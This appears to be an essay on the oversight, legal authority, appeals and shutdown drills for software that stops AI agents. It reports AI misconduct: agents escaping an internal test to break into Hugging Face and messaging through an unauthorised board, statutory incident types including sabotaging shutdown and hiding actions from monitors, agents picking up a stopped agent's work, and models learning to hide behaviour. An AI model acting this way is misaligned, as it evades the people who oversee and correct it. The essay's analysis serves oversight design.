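The paper also describes a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, tired reviewers will reward explanations that are confident and easy to skim. An enforcer that learned from its reviewers would have this problem too, since each false positive they carelessly confirmed would teach it that its judgment was correct.

This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some of the research it cites is only distantly related to enforcement, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI help. One objection it covers is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Its answer is that a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, while an agent acts. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt.

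Controlled experiments show automation bias more clearly, although most come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

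Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, found a smaller effect with a real system. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI advice and once without, at least two weeks apart. This crossover design shows what the advice changed, because each clinician's aided answers can be compared with their unaided ones.

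The advice helped overall. Clinicians alone were right 87.2% of the time, the AI alone about 91%, and clinicians using the AI 96.4%. But clinicians using the AI still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings, and 132 of those mistakes (45.5%) were on cases they had judged correctly without it. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they are biased is a poor test.

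When the AI was wrong, Wang's clinicians still got about 67% of readings right, far more than Dratsch's radiologists did. Wang's team had told them how accurate the system was, shown them examples of its errors and displayed a confidence level with each diagnosis. Dratsch's team, by contrast, had started with ten perfect suggestions. The tasks also differed, so the warnings may not explain the whole gap.

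*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Everyone identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to biased judgement than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Military training and teaching about AI may explain the difference, but the researchers say they can't prove it. As an example of too little trust in a machine, they cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

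Reviewers of enforcement flags may be especially prone to that opposite error. At the invented company, where about 91% of flags are false, a reviewer who lifted every pause without reading the case would usually be right but would release every real violation. The company therefore has to measure reviewers' accuracy on real violations and on false flags separately, rather than judge them by their overall accuracy.

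### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that the reviews it examined mostly recommended remedies without assessing how well they worked, though it notes that individual experiments have tested some.

One remedy is to have the reviewer read the log and the rule and record a decision before learning what the software concluded. This keeps the reviewer's judgement independent and leaves a record of how often the reviewer and the software disagree. It may not fully solve the problem, because everyone in the West Point comparison answered before seeing the advice, and the public still showed more bias than the cadets. It also takes longer, so a company might reserve it for deletions and other lasting sanctions.

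A related idea is to hide the AI's verdict when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues found that clinicians did worse with the AI than without it in part of the range where its output was uncertain. They estimated from the existing answers, without running a new trial, that withholding such diagnoses would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that hiding poor predictions helped when people were better than the software, but that showing every prediction was preferable when the software was better. A designer therefore needs to know whether people or the software are better at judging each kind of violation.

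Explaining an AI's verdict seems to help human reviewers less than expected. Healthcare Dive reports a study in which a systematically biased AI model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations of the model's reasoning did not significantly help the clinicians. The study included more than 450 clinicians, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

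Planted test cases measure a reviewer's attention directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers harmless but clearly wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect, even if approved. At the invented company, one planted case a day would take ten minutes of each reviewer's six hours. After 20 working days, a reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors has about a 1% chance of missing six or more, compared with 98% for one who catches half. The planted cases should include both justified and mistaken pauses, or a reviewer could pass by always giving the same answer. For reviewers who fail, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests a break, a change of task or retraining.

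Companies can also track the time people spend on each case. It is a warning sign if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated cases take no longer than simple ones. The approval rate alone is hard to interpret, because repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out. Faster reviews aren't necessarily careless, since Wang's clinicians took 9.4 seconds per scan with the AI and 14.0 without it, and were more accurate with it. Timing people is also a form of surveillance, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a case open without working on it.

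Rejecting an automated recommendation should take no more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort. Michigan's consultants proposed requiring extra work from examiners who disagreed with MiDAS.

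Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without being punished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing targets that reward fast approval and keeping oversight away from anyone who gains if the action goes ahead. The evidence for these changes is indirect. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-assisted hiring decisions, found that how thoroughly people checked the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. A reviewer with a quota of 110 cases a day is unlikely to check thoroughly. The study also offers early evidence that the way work is organised matters as well as the software.

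A final remedy is for the enforcer to hold only the actions that depend on the disputed one, which makes waiting cheaper and so gives the reviewer more time. Suppose the purchasing agent has 40 equally valuable tasks waiting, and three of them involve the unlisted supplier. If pausing all 40 costs $50 an hour, pausing those three costs $3.75. The timber order goes out, and the manager can wait for the finance director to call back. This argument rests on arithmetic, not on a trial. It also assumes that the fault is confined to the disputed task. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, all 40 tasks are suspect and the enforcer should pause the agent itself.

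### The reviewer who can only take the blame

Critics of human oversight object that a powerless reviewer protects only the company. The ten reviewers who clear the queue in three minutes a case would each sign about 110 decisions a day. If a wrongful pause ruined a customer's business, the company could name the reviewer who approved it, but the manager who hired ten people when the work needed 31 would not appear in the record.

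The objection is right about many arrangements. *Beyond Automation*, a paper about medicine, argues that a clinician can't meaningfully supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a reviewer meets these conditions. European law requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override them, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points out that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the company appointed and trained someone.

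Holding reviewers responsible can still help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, among other things, and people may well read more carefully when they expect to have to explain their decisions. But it is fair to hold reviewers responsible only for what they had the power to change. Whoever set the staffing levels, the flagging threshold and the time allowed per case is responsible for those choices, and the log should name that person alongside the reviewer.

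If a company can't give its reviewers that power, it should describe the enforcement as automatic. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* similarly says of agents that where approval is only a formality, the system is more autonomous in practice than its official policy states. Removing the reviewer would change little, and the executive who authorised the software would have to answer for its decisions.

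## Legal authority, appeal and redress

The executive who authorises an automatic enforcer also needs the legal right to stop the systems it targets. That right depends mostly on whose systems they are and whose computers they run on.

| Who stops the agent | Source of the right | Evidence needed | Who answers for a wrongful stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A firm stopping its own agent | Control of its own systems | Any suspicion will do | The firm, to the customers and suppliers it lets down |
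| A provider cutting off a customer | The contract | Whatever the contract requires, often a suspected breach of the usage rules | The provider, as far as the contract leaves it liable |
| A state ordering a company to act | A statute | The finding that the statute demands | The state, if the law allows a claim |
| A state acting on someone else's machine | Usually a warrant | Enough to persuade a judge | The state, if the law allows a claim |

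The victim of an attack has limited legal rights to respond. In July 2026, Hugging Face could lawfully cut off access to its own network. If it had entered OpenAI's computers to stop the agents there, it might have committed a crime, because the main US computer crime law has no general exception for self-defence. A company that programs its enforcer to strike back at attackers' machines runs the same legal risk.

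Contracts give providers a lot of freedom. Suppose a model provider wrongly cuts off the furniture maker, and a failed timber order costs the firm £20,000. The provider's standard terms may limit any claim to a year's fees, say £600. British courts can refuse to apply an unreasonable limit, but few small firms would go to court to challenge one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act says a good deal about people who oversee an AI system and much less about who else may stop it. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing one can:

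- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk AI system in a safe state, much as a hospital pump returns to a dose a clinician approved. It doesn't reserve stopping for people, so a company can let software halt the system as well. When software identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

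Article 14 probably wouldn't cover most enforcers of AI agents, because it applies only to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Software that pauses purchasing agents, for example, would probably be exempt. A European version of MiDAS, the Michigan fraud system, would probably be covered, since public authorities would use it to reclaim benefits.

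The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, companies therefore do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The leading US proposal, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

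The bill requires an official to make the determination, although companies could still let their own software stop their own systems. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and that officials would get no direct access to its servers. This is sensible, because a single government switch for every major model would be a very attractive target for intruders.

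The bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Any of these would count as a covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitor
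- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second of these requires any harm. If an agent hid one trivial action from a monitor, the secretary would have legal grounds for an order. The main restraint would be that the order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy of such incident". In terms of the earlier decision rule, that test counts the harm from delay but leaves out the harm from a mistaken stop. The secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules on shutdown, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat the requirement. A sentence requiring the secretary to weigh the harm from stopping against the harm from delay would fix this.

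The bill may also miss the kind of incident that made it famous. It excludes anything in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to technology that a company makes available to others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal security test. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured when the agents left it, but a statute written for emergencies shouldn't depend on that argument. The timing may explain the gap, since the sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Despite this, Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the break-in.

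Speed is another weakness. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, so the secretary might first hear of one long after it ended. The power would be more useful against a developer that refused to stop a continuing danger than against an agent making payments every forty seconds.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Meanwhile it would have to preserve the model and its records, which protects the evidence and makes the shutdown reversible.

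The smallest company covered, with $500 million a year in revenue from the system, would lose about $1.4 million of it for each day of a mistaken shutdown. If the company took the full 48 hours to petition and the secretary took the full five days to answer, the loss would reach about $9.6 million. The bill has no compensation clause. Customers would lose money too, and the bill gives them notice where practicable but no right to petition.

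Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines. That would easily persuade the smallest companies to obey, but it might not be enough for a company that earns more than that from the system, or over $7.3 billion a year. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which a large company would probably fear more.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy said his AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and that the company, not the government, would be responsible for using it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His description leaves open whether the company could let software activate the switch.

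On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further. Paul's example is a fair objection to a broad definition of "advanced", though a narrower definition would resolve it.

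A third bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could then act before an incident, which the Kill Switch Act's emergency clause does not allow. Officials would also need stronger evidence, because they would have to show that an incident is about to happen rather than that one already has.

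None of these bills had become law when the reports on them appeared. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page lists the House bill as in committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses.

### California's order and recommendations

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revisited the idea. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order does not require companies to install one, but directs officials and outside experts to recommend changes in the law by 16 November.

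The recommendations, released on 18 November, would require developers to show that they can shut down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

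The state makes sense as a backstop, because the developer usually knows more about the system and can act sooner. But the law would have to define refusal. A company that says it is still investigating has not clearly refused, and OpenAI's responders in June 2026 sincerely believed the test did not need to stop. The state could set a deadline, such as an hour from its request, and treat continued operation after that as refusal.

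The state also has to learn about incidents in time. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that incidents must meet a high bar, such as causing deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. The experts want companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. A 48-hour deadline is too slow for containment but may be fast enough for deciding whether a model should return to service.

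These are proposals, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December. Congress might also override them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

| Proposal | Who could order or start a stop | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Secretary of homeland security | After determining that a covered incident has occurred |
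| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company | When the company decides |
| Frontier Act (House) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| California recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |

### Removing malicious software by court order

The US government already uses software to act on thousands of privately owned computers at once. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a malicious program called PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. According to the department, hackers working for the Chinese government had used PlugX to control Windows computers and steal data.

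French police and Sekoia, a French security company, found that they could send infected computers a command that made the PlugX malware delete itself. The FBI tested the command and concluded that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. In August 2024 prosecutors obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. The last one expired on 3 January 2025. The FBI then arranged for internet providers to notify the computers' owners.

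A judge approved the target, the method and the period, and nobody had to approve each deletion. Since 2016, federal rules have let one judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more court districts, instead of requiring a separate warrant in each.

The approved action can be very narrow. In a similar operation in 2021, the FBI removed web shells, code that gave hackers remote control, from hundreds of email servers. It did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious software. By contrast, the Welchia worm tried to repair every machine it could reach without permission from anyone.

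Suppose criminals installed copies of an AI agent on 5,000 hijacked office computers. A warrant could identify the copies by a digital fingerprint and by the server they report to. It could allow software to block that connection for 14 days on no more than 5,000 machines. It could also require a log and prompt notice to each owner. This case is similar enough to PlugX that the same procedure should work.

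Identifying software by its file fingerprint works less well for an agent that somebody installed on purpose than for malware such as PlugX. Hardly anyone wants to keep PlugX, so a mistaken deletion does little harm. But thousands of honest firms might run the same purchasing agent as a fraudster, and a fingerprint would match all their copies, so almost every match would be a false positive. Because the fraud lies in what one copy does, the warrant would need to describe the forbidden behaviour, and software would then have to determine whether each copy had engaged in it.

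Warrants also take time. The FBI could wait for one because PlugX had been on some of the infected machines for years, but a judge can't hear evidence in the forty seconds between two payments. Courts could try to approve whole classes of action in advance, but the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the place and the things it covers. Permission to stop "any agent that misbehaves" would look like the general warrants this requirement was meant to prevent.

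PlugX also stayed the same while the warrants were in force. An AI agent might respond differently from one day to the next, so a command that was harmless in the FBI's tests could have other effects later. A warrant from Pennsylvania also does not give the FBI authority over a computer in Brazil.

If an agent runs in a provider's data centre, the state can order the provider to cut off one account. This is simpler and faster than sending commands to customers' machines under the PlugX procedure, and it gives the government less access to those machines. The PlugX procedure is best kept for software that the machines' owners never agreed to have. If it is used against agents, it should authorise blocking them before it authorises deleting them.

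### Appeal after automatic action

The owner of a stopped agent can't appeal without knowing that it was stopped and why. The notice should state the rule, the measurement that showed the breach, exactly what has been stopped, when the hold ends and how to reach a person who can lift it. The notice has to go to the owner, because telling the agent would be useless if the agent is paused and possibly harmful if someone has hijacked it.

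The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial template for appeals. An online platform that suspends an account must give reasons, allow the user at least six months to complain, and not decide the complaint by automated means alone. These rules cover platforms that spread users' content to the public, so they may not help a firm whose private agent loses access to an AI model.

An appeal should not suspend containment. Otherwise a fraudster would appeal and carry on, so the Kill Switch Act is right to keep an order in force during reconsideration. A sanction can wait for the appeal, because containment already prevents the harm. It is harder to defend the bill's rule that the order stands if the secretary does not answer within five days, because the company has no way to force an answer. A missed deadline could instead reduce the order to the next milder measure, for example from a shutdown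 to a limit on use.

Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal. Under the bill, the secretary would determine that an incident had occurred, issue the order and judge the first complaint about the order, leaving the court as the only outside check.

Automating appeals could create too many of them. If every owner at the invented company with a million daily sessions let an agent contest each pause, the 1,095 daily flags would lead to 1,095 appeals. Requiring a named person to submit each appeal would slow this down, as would grouping appeals about the same rule.

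### What a low reversal rate can hide

AI companies can count how many accounts they ban, how many owners appeal and how many appeals succeed. Anthropic, for example, publishes these counts. Very different systems can produce a low share of successful appeals, so a low share is not necessarily reassuring.

Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts, receives 5,000 appeals and reverses 200 bans. It could truthfully say that it reversed only 4% of the bans that people appealed, or 0.2% of all bans. If reviewers never reverse a correct ban, the number of reversals is

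bans × share that are wrong × share of wrongly banned owners who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong bans | 1,000 (1%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Wrongly banned owners who appeal | 400 (40%) | 400 (4%) |
| Successful appeals | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |

Company B makes ten times as many mistakes but publishes the same figures. The owners of the systems it wrongly acted against may not have understood the notice, or may have found it easier to open a new account than to appeal. Reviewers at both companies also reject half of the justified appeals, and the published figures would not show this either.

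A high reversal rate on appeal can overstate how often decisions are wrong, since people with good cases may be more likely to appeal. Michigan got a better measure of MiDAS's errors when it reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed and reversed most of them.

A company can do the same on a small scale by having people review a random sample of bans that nobody contested. In a sample of 500, careful reviewers would expect to find about three mistakes at Company A and about 50 at Company B. If a company published the number of mistakes found alongside its appeals data, customers would learn far more than they do from the reversal rate.

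### Paying for mistakes

A successful appeal restores access but does not compensate the owner for lost work. If the invented company automatically compensated owners for mistaken pauses, it would pay about $50,000 a day to prevent $950,000 of harm, so it could afford to do this. It would also have a reason to improve its detector, because each mistake would cost it money.

Some owners would provoke pauses to collect the money. The company could pay in service credits, limit how much each owner can receive, and refuse payment to anyone whose agent broke a rule.

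Compensation from a government is harder to obtain. US law lets people sue the federal government for some negligence by its employees, but it excludes many decisions that involve policy judgement, and an emergency shutdown may well be one of them. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act could reasonably argue that the prospect of a huge payout would make a secretary hesitate in a real emergency. A public fund would reduce that risk, since the money would not come from the secretary's own budget. It would also spare a company from bearing the whole cost of a mistaken shutdown meant to protect everyone else.

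### Approving the enforcer in advance

Appeals deal with one mistake at a time, but a body that approves the enforcer before deployment could prevent a faulty rule from affecting thousands of cases.

In 2024 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures, published a study of AI in regulatory enforcement. It also recommended that agencies weigh the benefits of algorithmic tools against their risks and train the staff who will use them. The advice is sound, but it is not binding and leaves each agency to judge its own software. Michigan's agency would have been a poor judge of its system because it had bought the system to find more fraud.

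A more demanding proposal would require Congress to approve a major AI system before the government uses it. The Senate already publicly examines and confirms the people who lead federal agencies. An automated enforcer could make more decisions in a day than those agencies' staff make in a year, so it seems odd not to examine the software publicly too.

Congress is slow, and developers change their software often. If Congress had to vote on every update, the government would have to keep using old versions with known faults. But without any further votes, the software might soon differ greatly from what Congress approved. Congress could instead approve limits on the enforcer's powers. Engineers could then repair the software freely but would need Congress's approval to widen those powers. A majority loyal to the president might still approve a dangerous system, so the courts would still be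 needed as a check.

Outside auditors could check the technical details that legislators can't, but they need to be independent of the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them, CalMatters reports. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would remove much of that pressure. Governments could do the same for companies that sell them enforcement software.

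### Responsibility before the stop

Some critics think developers' earlier choices deserve the attention that shutdown powers get. In UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy points out that California's order deals with stopping a model, whereas the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 required safeguards before training began. By contrast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes the House bill, told Reason that regulation could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting only the legal minimum when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

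Security practitioners make a similar complaint on more practical grounds. An agent can do damage only with the tools and logins that somebody gave it or failed to protect. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security sells software for monitoring agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and that firms should control their own agents and keep others out. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends giving each agent its own identity, permissions for one task and credentials that expire.

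If the furniture maker's agent had had a bank login that worked only from nine to five on weekdays, the payment at 2:10 on Saturday morning would have failed, and nobody would have needed to detect it, decide anything or hear an appeal. A limit that let the agent pay only approved suppliers would have blocked the payment during business hours too.

A company can restrict its agents' permissions and also keep the ability to shut them down, and the House bill does not prevent this. A shutdown is useful when permissions fail. But a law that punishes only the failure to stop an agent gives developers little reason to ask whether the agent needs a login at all. Lawsuits may give them more reason. California's case against OpenAI seeks to hold the company responsible for what its agents did. If the court agrees, careless permissions would be expensive even if the company had an excellent kill switch.

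## Testing whether the arrangement works

A company can't tell how good its kill switch is until someone uses it. The safest way to find out is a drill, in which staff deliberately stop a working agent and check what happens. Homeland Security News Wire calls this a stand-down drill and recommends that organisations give agents no access to their systems until they have passed one.

### A shutdown drill

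The furniture maker could run a practice drill on a quiet weekday, with a few £1 payments to a test supplier waiting in the agent's queue.

1. Issue the stop. The duty manager gives the order in the way the company would at 2 a.m., and a colleague notes the time.
2. Confirm that access is gone. The colleague tries to make a £1 payment with the agent's login, which the bank should refuse, and then tries the agent's other accounts.
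3. Confirm that nothing is still running in connected services. The agent may have scheduled a payment for Thursday, or the accounting software may retry failed payments every hour.
4. Check what the agent left half-finished. It may have ordered timber without paying for it, or marked an invoice as paid while the payment was still pending.
5. Restore the service. Staff correct the records, return the agent's access and watch for invoices that it pays twice.

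In the third step, staff should check the records of the bank and other services, not the agent's own dashboard. Participants in a May 2026 US government workshop warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Gulf News reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advises that emergency controls may also have to cut an agent's network access and its link to the infrastructure running its model.

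Restoring the service tests people as well as software. Gulf News points out that technical staff may know how to disconnect a system, while business staff know what the interruption affects, so a company should decide beforehand who can approve a restart. The furniture maker should time how long it takes to reach that person, since a mistaken freeze would last at least that long.

A weekday drill makes the arrangement look better than it is, because everyone is at work and expecting the drill. Once a weekday drill has gone well, the company should repeat it on a weekend without warning the duty manager. It should also test what happens when the monitor fails. US guidance recommends that developers have shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Staff can switch off the monitor in a rehearsal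 copy of the system and check whether the agent stops, as research jobs at OpenAI do when Control Room is unavailable.

### Agents that work together

Homeland Security News Wire says organisations should run the drill while agents are working as a team. Before the Hugging Face break-in, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. Testing the agents one at a time could have missed what they could do together.

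Agents can defeat a shutdown without intending to. Suppose the furniture maker adds a second agent, with its own bank login, to deal with overdue invoices. Staff test the two agents separately, and both stop when told. One night the software stops the purchasing agent halfway through its payments. The other agent finds the remaining invoices unpaid and pays them.

The number of agents also matters. If each of 30 agents stops properly in 99% of drills, and their failures are independent, all 30 will stop in only about 74% of drills. If the agents can pass work to one another, a single agent that fails to stop may take over the work of the other 29.

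A shutdown drill for a team of agents should begin by stopping one agent while the others run, to see whether any of them takes up its work. Staff can then stop the whole team and check every place where agents leave work for each other, such as shared folders and message queues. They should clear old messages before restarting the team, or an agent may carry out a request that the shutdown was meant to cancel.

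### What the official guidance asks for

The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published its advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Organisations don't have to follow the advice, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

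The main human decision, made before any technical control is chosen, is how much autonomy an agent needs. Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, argues in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that organisations should decide this first because more autonomy requires stronger controls. He describes agents that only make suggestions, agents that act with approval at each step and agents that act alone, and matches them to the NCSC's human in, on and out of the loop. Elsewhere, "on the loop" usually means that a human can veto the agent's actions. A company should write down which meaning it uses, or two managers could approve different arrangements under the same name.

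The NCSC advises organisations to run every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls what the agent can reach. Organisations should also be able to "pull the plug" immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. A person or a program could do that. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx says someone must be able to stop an agent "without a meeting", which is a useful standard for the first step of a drill.

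The American guidance is more detailed. The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say that companies using such agents may apply them too. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the guide's "SI agents" are AI agents.

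The table separates the work software does under the guide from the decisions people make. It is based partly on a summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

| Stage | Automatic action | Human decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | Software enforces a written policy for defined scenarios | Staff set severity criteria and run drills, and leaders accept the risk before a run starts |
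| Detect | Monitors watch the model, its harness, the computer and the network | Staff define what each agent may do and test the monitors |
| Respond | Software shuts down the affected runs and pauses similar agents | People verify the key facts |
| Recover | Software can replay the incident against the new controls | Someone documents the decision to restart and the remaining risk |
| Report | None | The organisation tells victims, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

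The agencies automate the stop and leave the restart to people, which is close to the rule of holding first and deciding later. They also want models from a different family to cross-check the facts of an incident, which should reduce the risk of a shared blind spot. The replay needs some care if the incident happened during training. The agencies warn against recovery procedures that make later misbehaviour harder to detect, and a model that had learned to hide the behaviour might pass as easily as one that had stopped.

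The guide defines an incident more narrowly than an enforcer needs. NIST, NSA and CISA count significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, such as unauthorised financial transactions. But if an outsider hijacked the agent, they treat its actions as instructed, so the hijacking would not be this kind of incident. The furniture maker's software can't distinguish the two cases at the time and has to freeze the account either way, so one stop procedure should cover both.

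A co-founder of Mitiga criticises the same definition in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He adds that the guide's list of places to monitor omits the logins and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act, and that the guide does little for outsiders harmed by agents. His company sells incident response, but his point about logins is sound, because a bank's record of a payment doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

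National Law Review predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and will influence contracts and insurance questionnaires. The practices will probably change too. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incidents, after workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than human responders can react.

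### Six measures to keep

A drill shows whether a stop works on the day of the drill. An organisation needs regular figures to find out how the arrangement performs the rest of the time, though each figure can look good for a bad reason.

| Measure | Bad value | Deceptively good value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from violation to stop | Longer than the time until serious harm | A short average that omits violations nobody noticed |
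| Share of activity monitored | Any gap that includes agents able to do serious damage | 99%, when the other 1% can spend money |
| Wrongful stops | Mistakes cost more than the stops prevent | Almost none, because the detector rarely flags anything |
| Time to reverse a wrongful stop | Longer than the owner can do without the agent | A few minutes, counted from when a reviewer opens the case |
| Share of machine decisions that reviewers overturn | High enough that the action costs more than it saves | Close to zero, because reviewers approve everything |
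| Planted cases that reviewers catch | Half | All of them, because they are easy to recognise |

Both the average and the median time to stop a violation can hide the worst cases. If software stops 95 violations in two minutes each and people take three days to find another five, the median is two minutes and the average is about 3.6 hours. The organisation should therefore report the slowest cases separately. TechRadar's contributor writes that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not investigate an incident like that or include it accurately in its figures.

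Wrongful stops should be measured both as a share of all flags and as a share of legitimate sessions. At the invented company with a million daily sessions, the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate sessions, yet about 91% of its flags are wrong. The first figure makes the detector look better, but customers whose agents the company has paused would care more about the second.

The average time to reverse a mistake is misleading if it covers only mistakes already reversed. Suppose a company has lifted 40 wrongful pauses, each within an hour, while ten others have lasted a week and are still in force. Its average reversal time is under an hour because it excludes the ten pauses whose owners have the strongest complaints.

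### A quarterly review

In a hypothetical online marketplace, software can pause sellers' AI agents, and reviewers check every pause. In spring the software paused 5,000 agents, and the reviewers lifted 400 of the pauses, or 8%. In summer it again paused 5,000, but the reviewers lifted 50, or 1%. The security team reports that the detector has improved.

It may have, but the reviewers may also have stopped reading the cases. If they never lift a correct pause, both explanations fit the figures.

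| | Spring | Summer with a better detector | Summer with inattentive reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful pauses | 500 | About 63 | 500 |
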